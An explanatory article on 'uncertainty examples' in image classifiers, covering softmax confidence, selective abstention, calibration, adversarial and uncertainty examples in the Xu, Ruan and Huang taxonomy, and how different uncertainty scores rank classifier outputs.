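# Uncertainty examples: inputs that people classify easily and a neural network does not

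## How a classifier reports doubt and what a system does with it

An uncertainty example is an input that people label easily but for which a neural network scores no label clearly above the rest. The term comes from work on the safety of image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Most of that work concerns confident mistakes. In an uncertainty example, by contrast, the network's top label may be right, but its lead over the other labels is so small that a machine or procedure that needs the answer may have to do without it.

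Suppose a neural network has to label a clearly handwritten 3 on an envelope as a 3, 5 or 8. Any postal clerk could read the digit at a glance, but the network gives it a 39% probability of being a 3, 32% of being a 5 and 29% of being an 8, much as it would for a smudge.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, which engineers call a score or logit. A higher score means more evidence for that label, but scores have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that they add up to one:

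pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for label k and pₖ is its probability. For a 3 that the network classifies easily, the scores might be 4 for "3", 2 for "5" and 1 for "8". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. For the 3 on the envelope, scores of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9 have exponentials of 9.0, 7.4 and 6.7, which give the probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29% above.

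*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual convention of treating the label with the highest probability as the network's prediction and that probability as its confidence. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities. It is 73 percentage points for the well-behaved 3 and 7 points for the 3 on the envelope.

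Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12.2, 12.0 and 11.9 would give the same nearly even probabilities as 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, so the probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether the picture strongly resembled all three digits or hardly resembled any. The lowest possible confidence depends on the number of labels. It is about 33% with three labels, 10% with ten, and 0.1% with the thousand labels of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs that researchers use as a standard test. A confidence of 39% is therefore close to the minimum for a three-label classifier, but with a thousand labels it might be well above the probability of any other label.

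All possible inputs can be pictured as points in a space, with similar images close together. The network divides this space into regions, one for each label, and a decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the top two labels tie. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) draw this space for a classifier of cats and dogs, using distance from the boundary to represent softmax confidence. This picture is only approximate because scores can change faster in some parts of the space than in others. Two images with equal confidence may therefore need different amounts of pixel change to get a different label.

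### Abstaining, and what it costs

A system can ignore confidence and always act on the top label. Many systems instead set a confidence threshold and abstain below it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define such a system as a classifier h, which picks the label, paired with a score g, which measures confidence. Given an input x and a threshold τ, the system returns h(x) when g(x) is at least τ and gives no label otherwise. The score is often the softmax confidence, but it need not be a probability, since what matters for this purpose is how it ranks the inputs.

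A system's fallback is what it does after abstaining. Guo and colleagues mention a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its detection network can't confidently tell whether something is in the way, and a diagnostic system that passes the case to a doctor. US Postal Service machines can now read about 99% of addresses, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), and images of the rest go to a centre in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees deal with about 2.3 million of them a day. The article calls these addresses illegible, but many must be illegible only to the machines, since USPS employs people to read them.

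Abstention was part of neural digit reading from early on. At the end of the 1980s Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network on digits from zip codes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. Their network answered only if its strongest output exceeded one threshold, its second strongest stayed below another, and the gap between the two exceeded a third. To get the error rate on handwritten digits down to 1%, they had to let it abstain on 9% of them. (They chose the thresholds on the same digits they tested on, which flatters the figure.)

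Le Cun and colleagues' network mislabelled 3.4% of 2,707 test digits, about 92, all of them handwritten. When it abstained on 9% of the 2,007 handwritten digits, about 181, its error rate on the rest was 1%, or about 18 mistakes. So it would have mislabelled about 74 of the digits it abstained on, and its top label was right for the other 107 or so. They did not record how many of those 107 a person would have read at a glance.

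This trade-off is between coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv plot the two against each other for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network is wrong on about 5% of images at full coverage. If it answers only the 80% of images on which it is most confident, its selective risk is about 0.5%.

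That tenfold improvement is why people build systems this way, but the network also withholds many right answers. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the network makes about 500 mistakes at full coverage and about 40 on the 8,000 images it still answers. The 2,000 abstentions therefore include about 460 mistakes and 1,540 right answers. The network is several years old, but a newer classifier that is right 95% of the time and abstains on a fifth of its inputs must also abstain mostly on inputs it had right.

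A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the same network could answer 95% of the images with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real systems fall short of this ideal and trace the gap to several sources. Some inputs have no predictable label, and some classifiers are too weak for the task. Scores can also rank answers badly, giving some right answers lower confidence than wrong ones. This happens when a network labels an easily read digit correctly but with only 39% confidence.

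The threshold also has no natural value. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, point out that the obvious choice of 0.5 refuses practically nothing in a problem with two labels, because the top label always has at least half the probability. They propose setting thresholds so that the refused predictions are right no more often than coin tosses plausibly would be. The CIFAR-10 system at 80% coverage fails that test badly, since 77% of the predictions it withholds are right. Whether this is too much caution depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a call on the fallback, and Kashani Motlagh and colleagues deliberately leave that comparison out.

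### Calibration and underconfidence

Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses "overconfident" and "underconfident" for models whose predictions are on average too certain or too uncertain. If 90 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.6 are right, the classifier is underconfident at that level.

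The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the difference between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the day were overconfident, and for years that was the standard complaint. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer image classifiers on ImageNet and found all of them underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094. If all its bins err in the same direction, its average confidence was only about 77%.

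Much of this miscalibration is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant, T, before the softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the top label stays the same. Hekler and colleagues used this method to cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. It works best on images like those used to choose T. When the researchers heavily corrupted the images, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, another of the three models.

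Lowering the temperature does much less for a single awkward input. With T = 0.5, confidence rises from 84% to 98% on the easy 3, but only from 39% to 45% on the 3 from the envelope. Rabanser and Papernot find that such rescaling rarely changes how a model ranks its inputs, so if coverage stays fixed, nearly the same images go to the fallback as before. If the threshold stays fixed instead, sharpening reduces the number of abstentions. In an overconfident network, the correction lowers confidence, and *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) notes that a single temperature then makes the correct predictions more underconfident.

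A perfectly calibrated network could still have uncertainty examples, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 100 pictures and labels 60 of them correctly. It is calibrated at that confidence level, even if any adult would label each of the 100 pictures in half a second.

### Doubt from the input and doubt from the model

Sometimes the probabilities spread out because the input is ambiguous. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten 5 that looks like the letter S. In extreme cases the strokes are the same, and even a skilled reader cannot tell them apart. The paper's other example is a person who knows nothing about mushrooms and cannot tell from a mushroom's looks whether it is poisonous. That doubt shrinks as the person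 learns. Researchers call the first kind of doubt aleatoric and the second epistemic.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, explains the difference using p(y|x), the true probability of each label y given the input x. If half the people who draw a certain squiggle mean a 5 and half mean an S, the correct output is 50–50, even for a network that has learned p(y|x) exactly. This uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p(y|x).

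An input that people classify easily should show little of the first kind of uncertainty. The reference labels in image classification generally come from people, so if nearly everyone quickly and confidently calls a picture a 3, p(y|x) puts nearly all its weight on 3, and the network should give 3 a probability close to 100%. If it instead splits its probability 39%, 32% and 29% among three classes, the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the picture.

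This follows only if people and the network saw the same image. Before Le Cun and colleagues shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels, other software cut it out of the zip code and often broke 5s apart. A clerk holding the envelope would read such a 5 easily, but the network received only a fragment that might have puzzled the clerk too. *JUCAL* notes more generally that extra measurements of an input can remove doubt that looked irreducible.

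Softmax probabilities do not show why a classifier is uncertain. *Position* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that the spread of the softmax output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer who relies on that finding will take probabilities of 39, 32 and 29 percent as a sign that the digit is ambiguous, which is wrong for the 3 on the envelope.

The division between the model's ignorance and ambiguity in the input is itself disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. It constructs a case where no amount of data of the kind the model meets in use removes the doubt, yet a single observation gathered in a different way removes all of it. The success of temperature scaling also suggests that some doubt fits neither category. Dividing the network's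 logits by a constant adds no information about any image, so the underconfidence this corrects was hardly due to ignorance or ambiguity. It seems safest to use "the model's ignorance" loosely, for whatever doubt remains once the input itself is clear.

### Small changes to an input

Much of the research on classifier failures starts from one ordinary input and examines inputs close to it. A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a set distance ε of a given input x, written {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, where δ is the change and ‖δ‖ its size. There are several ways to measure size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L₂ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by up to 0.1 at once, giving an L₂ distance of up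 to 2.8. The definition does not guarantee that people would see the same digit in every image in the ball.

An adversarial example is an input, usually changed slightly on purpose, to which the network confidently gives a label that people would reject. The standard recipe starts with a correctly labelled picture and looks inside its ball for a change that flips the label: a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the network's top label. Galil and El-Yaniv give the formula for an early and cheap way of trying this, the fast gradient sign method:

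x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

In this formula, f(x) is the network's output, and the loss measures how badly that output fits the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the fit worse, and the method changes each pixel's brightness by ε in that direction.

The condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) does not take confidence into account. Galil and El-Yaniv note that a picture just past the decision boundary may get its wrong label with very low confidence, in which case a confidence threshold can catch it. To get the wrong label past the threshold, an attacker has to move the picture further beyond the boundary. An attacker who only wants to send more inputs to the fallback can stop before the boundary, without changing the label.

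## What counts as an uncertainty example, and how it differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is usually identified by a changed label. This test misses a picture that an attacker has moved close to the decision boundary but not across it. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) named such pictures uncertainty examples in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*. They start from the idea that a network should decide as a person would on the same picture, and they count a mismatch as a safety risk, including a mismatch over whether the picture has a clear answer.

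### The network's decision and the human decision

Xu, Ruan and Huang write the network's decision on an input x as l(x). If k is the label with the highest probability pₖ, and γ is a threshold that the engineer chooses, then

l(x) = k if pₖ − pⱼ > γ for every other label j, and l(x) = 0 otherwise.

The network therefore has a clear label only if its margin is above γ. With γ at 10 percentage points, the easy 3 from the earlier example gets l(x) = 3, because its margin is 73 points. The 3 on the envelope has a margin of 7 points, so it gets l(x) = 0.

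A margin threshold and a confidence threshold can give different results for the same input. Suppose a network with ten labels gives a digit a 40% probability of being a 3 and about 7% for each of the other labels. The margin is 33 points, so l(x) = 3, but a system that abstains below 50% confidence would give no label. If the network instead gives 52% to 3 and 48% to 8, the same system would label the digit a 3, even though l(x) = 0. Whether a system abstains on an uncertainty example therefore depends on the score and threshold it uses.

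The human decision is O(x), where O stands for an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings don't matter. O(x) = 3 means that a person sees a 3, and O(x) = 0 means that the person cannot decide. This simplification has no rule for two cases that may arise: two people may read the same scrawl differently, or one person may need ten seconds to decide. The paper's abstract describes uncertainty examples as inputs that "humans can tell easily", but O does not measure how easily a person decides.

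Both decisions are necessary because neither reliably predicts the other. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) compared people's uncertainty about inputs with neural networks' uncertainty estimates. The researchers expected a correlation but found no clear one. People and networks both tended to be less certain about more complex inputs, but among inputs of similar complexity, their uncertainty was largely unrelated. So a small margin alone is weak evidence that a person would also struggle with the picture.

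### The nine cases

The definition begins with a picture x on which the person and the network agree, and on which both have a clear answer. Somebody then makes a small change to it, which gives a new picture x̂. The person may still see the same digit, may see a different one, or may no longer be able to tell. The network has the same three possibilities, which makes nine combinations. For an original that both label as a 3, Xu, Ruan and Huang sort them like this:

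| | Network still labels it 3 | Network clearly gives another label | Network has no clear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People still see a 3** | No error | Adversarial example | Uncertainty example |
| **People see another digit** | Invariance example | No obvious error | Uncertainty example |
| **People cannot decide** | Adversarial example | Adversarial example | No error |

In the top row, people still read the changed picture as a 3. The change might be one stroke thickened by a pixel. If the network also labels the picture 3 by a wide margin, there is no problem. If it now gives "8" a probability of 90%, the picture is an adversarial example. If its probabilities flatten to 39%, 32% and 29%, as on the envelope, the picture is an uncertainty example.

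In the middle row, the change turns the picture into a different digit. For example, closing the two gaps on the left side of a 3 makes it an 8. If the network still confidently labels the picture 3, it has failed to respond to a change that mattered, and the picture is an invariance example. If it labels the picture 8, as people do, it is correct. If it gives no clear label to what is now a clear 8, the picture is an uncertainty example whose right answer differs from the original label.

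A change that turns a 3 into an 8 can count as "small" because the usual measures of size take no account of meaning. Suppose changing seven pixels from black to white is enough to close both gaps in the 3. The L₂ distance is then √7, or about 2.6. A faint haze over the whole picture can have a larger distance, 2.8, and still leave the digit readable to anyone. Training a network to keep its label throughout a ball of radius 2.8 around each image would therefore train it to produce invariance examples.

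In the bottom row, the ink is so smeared that nobody can read the digit. The network should have no clear label for it either, and if it has none, there is no error. If the network confidently labels it "3" or "8", the picture is an adversarial example in Xu, Ruan and Huang's scheme. This definition is broader than the common one because it includes a smeared 3 that the network still confidently labels 3. Nobody can show that this label is wrong, so the error is in the network's confidence.

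Networks can make that error without any original picture. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an image of noise, constructed by Nguyen and colleagues, that a network confidently labelled a television. Such "fooling images" resemble the bottom row of the table but don't belong in it, because they don't start as something that both people and the network recognise.

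The middle cell of the table contains every picture for which both decisions changed to another clear label, but the two new labels may differ. If people now see an 8 and the network confidently labels the picture 5, the network has made an ordinary mistake. Xu, Ruan and Huang write only that no obvious error can be inferred for this cell. A table with a separate row for each digit would count this picture as an adversarial example.

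A computer can work out l(x̂) for millions of pictures, but only people can supply O(x̂). Xu, Ruan and Huang's search program, DeepQuant, therefore gives every picture in a small enough ball the same human label as the original. That leaves only the top row, so the program looks for adversarial and uncertainty examples but not invariance examples. If the assumption that the label stays the same fails, the program will report some pictures as uncertainty examples that people could not classify either.

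### Reachability examples

Xu, Ruan and Huang define one more risk, which is not in the table because it concerns a single label's probability and not the network's decision. A person may expect that a small change to a picture x can only raise the probability of some label j by less than a limit r, say 20 percentage points. A changed picture x̂ that raises it by r or more is a reachability example: pⱼ(x̂) ≥ pⱼ(x) + r.

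The easy 3 began with probabilities of 84% for "3", 11% for "5" and 4% for "8". Suppose a small change brings them to 60%, 35% and 5%. The label is still right and the margin is still 25 points, so this doesn't count as an error in the table. But the probability of "5" has risen by about 24 points, which makes the picture a reachability example. It might be an early warning that the network is more sensitive to the change than it should be.

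A picture can also be an uncertainty example without being a reachability example. With ten labels, a network might start with 90% for "3" and about 1% for each other digit, and end with 10% for all ten. The network is then as uncertain as possible, but no label has gained more than about 9 percentage points. The definition of a reachability example also does not depend on whether label j is correct, so it includes pictures that make the network much more confident in the right answer. Reachability examples are therefore a poor substitute for either of the other categories.

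### Where uncertainty examples end and adversarial examples begin

Suppose a small change to the 3 makes the network assign 41% to "8", 36% to "3" and 23% to "5". The top label is wrong, so many researchers would call the picture an adversarial example. But the margin between the top two labels is 5 points, which is below the threshold γ of 10 points, so l(x̂) = 0 and the picture counts as an uncertainty example.

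Uncertainty examples therefore include two kinds of failure with very different consequences. If a system abstains on the picture with 41% for "8", it avoids an error, as its designers intended. If it abstains on the 3 with probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29%, it withholds a correct answer. A system that always acts on the top label gets the first picture wrong, but its low confidence on the 3 does no harm. So a count of uncertainty examples would be hard to interpret unless it separated correct top labels from wrong ones.

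How many pictures change category depends on γ, and the effect can be large. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software from the Lens of Uncertainty*, measured the margins of pictures from four standard attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in smaller steps, DeepFool heads for the nearest decision boundary, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W) searches for the smallest change that will do. For each network the researchers began with 9,000 pictures that it labelled correctly. The average margins, in percentage points, were:

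| Network and pictures | Before the attack | BIM | C&W | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 99.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 1.2 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 78.8 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 5.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of network and attack, the average margin is below 10 points. We can't work out exactly how many individual pictures are below 10 from an average, but if the average is very low, most of them must be. For example, margins can't be negative, so if the C&W pictures for LeNet-5 have an average margin of 0.2 points, at most 2% of them can have a margin above 10. The other 98% or more are uncertainty examples if γ is 10 points, provided that people can still read them, but nearly all of them are adversarial examples if γ is zero.

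This results more from when the attacks stop than from what attackers could do. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attack of this sort lowers the probability of the right label until another label overtakes it, perhaps by 51% to 49%, and then stops. They also tried DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, two programs that test networks by making random changes to pictures. The wrongly labelled pictures from these programs had average margins between 38 and 66 points, since one random change can carry a picture far past the boundary. Most attacks could also continue after the label flips and build up a larger margin, but this would change the picture more.

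Raising γ can only move a changed picture from a clear label to no clear label. At γ = 0, an uncertainty example needs an exact tie. At γ = 75 points, even the easy 3, with its margin of 73, has no clear label, so it could no longer serve as the definition's starting picture, which the network must label clearly. Xu, Ruan and Huang leave the choice of γ to the user, so the uncertainty examples reported in two studies may be quite different things.

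### Uncertainty examples on the way to adversarial ones

Uncertainty examples and adversarial examples are also close together in the space of inputs. Suppose the network confidently labels x as a 3 and a slightly changed version, x̂, as an 8. The mixture (1 − t)x + tx̂ changes gradually from x to x̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Let D(t) be the probability the network gives "3" for this mixture minus the highest probability it gives any other label. D is above γ at t = 0 and below −γ at t = 1. A typical network's probabilities change continuously with the brightness of the pixels, so D must be zero for some t in between. At that point "3" ties with another label for the highest probability, and the margin is zero.

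If people still see a 3 in the mixture, it is an uncertainty example. It also lies in the same perturbation ball as x̂, because a straight line between two points in a ball stays inside it. So if people see the same digit throughout a ball that contains an adversarial example, the ball must also contain uncertainty examples. But a ball can contain uncertainty examples without containing an adversarial example, because the network's margin may shrink almost to zero without any other label taking a clear lead. Ruling out uncertainty examples is therefore a stricter requirement than ruling out adversarial examples.

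This argument needs two qualifications. Digital pictures have a limited number of brightness levels, so a real sequence of pictures moves in steps and might skip a very narrow band of low margins. The argument also guarantees only a tie between two labels. Xu, Ruan and Huang place uncertainty examples near the point where all the decision boundaries meet, and the score that guides their search (the KL divergence) favors probabilities that are close to equal across every label. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% satisfy their margin rule but are far from that point. The route from a 3 to an 8 normally crosses a two-way tie, but it need not pass near a point where the network gives all ten digits the same probability.

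### Altered pictures and natural ones

Xu, Ruan and Huang define uncertainty examples only among slightly altered images. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the 3 on the envelope, which nobody has altered. But their abstract describes uncertainty examples more broadly, as inputs where "humans can tell easily, but the network is unsure", and the 3 fits that description.

The restriction may exclude very little. Distance is symmetric, so if x̂ is within a small distance of x, then x is within the same distance of x̂. The envelope's 3 therefore meets even the strict definition if people and the network both clearly label some nearby picture as a 3. Such a picture will often exist, because small changes easily move a network's probabilities. The effect on a sorting machine is also the same whether an attacker or a poor pen caused the awkward strokes. So it makes sense to use the term for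 both natural and altered pictures, and to mention which kind a study used, since a search near chosen pictures can't show how often the problem occurs in the post.

The conclusion of the paper's journal version, which appeared online in 2022, describes uncertainty examples as a risk when people and the network are both unsure of their decisions. That is the bottom right cell of the table, where the paper finds no error. This description is probably a slip, because the definition, the table and the examples all treat uncertainty examples as pictures that people can read.

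### Earlier versions of the idea

Xu, Ruan and Huang seem to have coined the name "uncertainty examples". They present these inputs as a class of risk that nobody had studied before, but parts of the idea are older.

In a paper that first appeared in November 2015, Papernot and colleagues list four goals an attacker might have. Confidence reduction means lowering the network's confidence so that the class becomes ambiguous. Misclassification means getting any label other than the original one. In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants a particular label and may build the input from scratch, such as speckles that the network labels as a digit. In source/target misclassification, the attacker takes an existing input, such as a 3, and makes the network give it a particular wrong label, such as 8.

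Confidence reduction is close to the idea of an uncertainty example, but looser. An attacker who lowers the network's confidence on a 3 from 99% to 80% has reduced confidence, but the network still gives the image a clear label. The goal also fits a little awkwardly in the paper, which describes the attacker as wanting an incorrect classification. The main experiment pursued source/target misclassification. The researchers calculated how each pixel affected the output for each label, then changed the most useful pixels. They could make the network classify handwritten digits as any chosen class 97% of the time, changing on average about 4% of the input, or roughly 32 of 784 pixels. Xu, Ruan and Huang cite the paper for this attack and don't discuss the goal of reducing confidence.

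Zhang and colleagues came closer in April 2020, five months before Xu, Ruan and Huang's paper. They had noticed that unchanged pictures usually have large margins and successful attacks usually have small ones, so they set out to make exceptions, including correctly labelled pictures with small margins. As a second measure of doubt, they ran the network 50 or 100 times on the same picture, switched off a random selection of its units each time, and recorded how often the label differed from the original.

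Their program, KuK (short for "to Know the UnKnown"), uses a genetic algorithm. It adds random noise to a starting picture to make variants, and keeps those that come closest to the goal. It then combines pairs by swapping pixels, adds more noise, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The researchers gave it 200 correctly labelled starting pictures for each network. The goal was a variant with the right top label, a margin below 30 points and a different label in more than 60% of the repeated runs. The program succeeded for 172 pictures with LeNet-5, 152 with MobileNet, 67 with ResNet-20 and 58 with NIN. The average margins of these variants were between 6 and 9 points.

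Zhang and colleagues also looked for pictures with small margins and little disagreement between runs. Xu, Ruan and Huang's rule doesn't take that disagreement into account, so these pictures matter here too. On ResNet-20, the program found 168 that kept the right top label, with an average margin of 6.5 points. If people can recognise them, they are effectively uncertainty examples of the kind that would cause needless abstentions. But Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to label the pictures, so they didn't test the human half of the definition. They avoided rotations and limited how far any pixel could change to keep the pictures recognisable, but a limit of 0.3 is large if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

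A test of an existing defence gives a reason to distinguish uncertainty examples from adversarial examples. The defence makes many slightly altered copies of a network and treats an input as an attack if the copies often disagree about it. On NIN, it correctly sorted 97.5% of ordinary pictures and standard attacks, but only 5.5% (about 34) of the 615 pictures that KuK had made. Of those 615, 234 had the right top label and a small margin, so the defence must have flagged at least 200 of these as attacks. A system with such a filter would reject them even if it had no confidence threshold.

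Together, earlier studies had already described the attacker's goal and a way to produce correctly labelled inputs with small margins. Xu, Ruan and Huang added a comparison between the network's uncertainty and an explicit human decision. This comparison distinguishes an unclear picture from a clear one that the network handles badly, so it is a real contribution, though a smaller one than discovering a new failure.

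### Other names for the same problem

The term does not seem to have caught on. Other researchers usually study parts of the problem under other names. Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo (2024), in *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks*, review the same subject without using the term. They write that attacks can cause "underconfidence" as well as overconfidence, and their example of confidence reduction is an altered picture of a dog that the network classifies less confidently than the original. Their short reference list includes Zhang and colleagues but not Xu, Ruan and Huang.

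These names have different meanings. "Confidence reduction" and "uncertainty attack", the phrase Ledda and colleagues use, describe an attacker's goal. In work on calibration, such as that of Hekler and colleagues, "underconfidence" usually describes a whole group of predictions. Zhang and colleagues call their correctly labelled pictures "benign examples", a category that also includes every easy picture the network gets right. Only "uncertainty example" refers to a single input and specifies that people can classify it. Searching for that phrase alone will miss nearly all the relevant experiments, but most of the experiments found under the other names measured the network's uncertainty without checking what people saw.

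## Scoring how unsure the network is

A network with ten labels returns ten probabilities, and a system that may abstain has to reduce them to one number to compare with a threshold. Several methods do this, and all of them score the network as sure when one label has nearly all the probability and as unsure when all labels are equally probable. Between these extremes, two methods can rank the same pair of cases in opposite orders.

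### Four scores from one set of probabilities

Write p₁ for the highest probability in an output, p₂ for the second highest, and so on down to pₘ, where m is the number of labels. Four common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Most unsure when |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability (confidence) | p₁ | the leading label has little probability |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | the top two labels tie |
| Entropy | H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ | the probability is spread over many labels |
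| Divergence from uniform | D = −(1/m) Σ log(m pₖ) | all m labels are equally likely |

Entropy rises as the network becomes less sure, while the other three scores fall. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and log m when all m labels are equally probable. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) divides entropy by log m, so the score runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of labels.

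The four scores always give the same ranking when there are two labels, because p₁ fixes p₂, but they can disagree with as few as three. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives the example of two images, the first with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1% and the second with 55%, 23% and 22%. The network is surer of the first image by top probability, but surer of the second by margin, with a lead of 32 points against 21. Entropy gives the same ranking as top probability here, at 0.72 for the first image and 1.00 for the second (using natural logarithms, as in all the examples below).

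### A dead tie that scores as safe

Xu, Ruan and Huang use two of these scores. Their labelling rule uses the margin. Their search for uncertainty examples uses D, and treats an input as a risk when D falls below a limit ε that the developer chooses. The two scores can disagree badly. Take three outputs from a network with ten labels:

- Output A gives 0.91 to one label and 0.01 to each of the other nine.
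- Output B gives 0.48 and 0.46 to two labels and 0.0075 to each of the other eight.
- Output C is a tie between two labels, with 0.000001 on each of the other eight.

For A, the leading label contributes log(10 × 0.91), or 2.21, and each of the others contributes log(10 × 0.01), or −2.30. The ten terms add up to −18.5, so D is 1.85. The same steps for B and C give:

| Output | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | D |
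|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| B: near tie | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| C: dead tie | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 8.89 |

By margin, A is clear and both B and C are uncertainty examples. By D, however, C (the dead tie) is by far the safest of the three, and A (the confident answer) is barely safer than B (the near tie). Changing ε doesn't help, because any ε high enough to catch C, such as 9, also flags A.

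The problem is that D gives every label the same weight, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. In output C, each of the eight unlikely labels adds 1.15 to the score, while the two likely labels together subtract only 0.32. If those eight probabilities shrank toward zero, D would grow without limit, even though the network would be no closer to choosing between the two likely labels. So D mostly measures how small the probabilities of the unlikely labels are.

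Entropy does better, but it still ranks C as more certain than B. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of possible labels, which is about 1.6 for A, 2.7 for B and 2.0 for C. These numbers describe the outputs sensibly, but B and C are almost equally bad for a system that must act on one label, because the top label in each has a probability of about one half.

D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Xu, Ruan and Huang average over the uniform distribution. Averaging over the network's own probabilities instead gives log m − H, which is 1.80 for A, 1.61 for C and 1.30 for B. The exact tie (C) would then at least rank below the confident answer (A).

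If D is close to zero, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so the margin must be tiny too. By Pinsker's inequality, the margin can't exceed √(2D), so any input with D below 0.005 has a margin below 10 percentage points. A search that drives D to zero will therefore find inputs that satisfy the margin rule, but it will miss two-way ties like C.

Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, use the same divergence as a training target. They continue training a classifier that may abstain on its original data, while lowering D on held-out images that it got wrong. They prove that the confidence of an ideally trained classifier never exceeds the true probability of the most likely label. If a clear input is equally represented in both parts of the training, their objective implies a confidence of (1 + λ/m)/(1 + λ), where λ is the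 weight on lowering D. With ten labels and their usual λ of 0.5, the confidence is 70%, even if the right label is certain. This may suit a system where mistakes are serious, but it also moves the confidence on clear inputs closer to the threshold.

### Disagreement between several outputs

Other scores compare several outputs for the same input. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout, which Zhang and colleagues used, imitates an ensemble by switching off random units in a single network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods and uses the variance of the outputs to measure uncertainty.

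Another approach splits the doubt in the averaged output into two parts. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give the usual formula:

H(p̄) = average of H(pⁱ) + average of KL(pⁱ ‖ p̄)

Here pⁱ is the output of network i and p̄ is the average of all the outputs. The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the individual networks. The second is the disagreement between them, called mutual information.

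Suppose one network gives a digit a 90% probability of being a 3, a second gives it 20%, and both put the rest on 8. The average is 55% for 3 and 45% for 8, which has an entropy of 0.69. The two networks' own entropies average 0.41, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.28. If both networks instead gave 55% for 3 and 45% for 8, the average and its entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero.

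Networks can agree perfectly on an uncertainty example. If five networks all give the 3 on the envelope the same label probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29%, a system that abstains only when the networks disagree will answer. Hofman and colleagues also describe a version of the disagreement score that ignores differences in confidence and counts only disagreement about the top label. For each network, it takes the probability the network gives its own top label, subtracts the probability it gives the ensemble's top label, and averages the results across networks. In the first example, the difference is 0 for one network and 0.6 for the other, so the average is 0.3.

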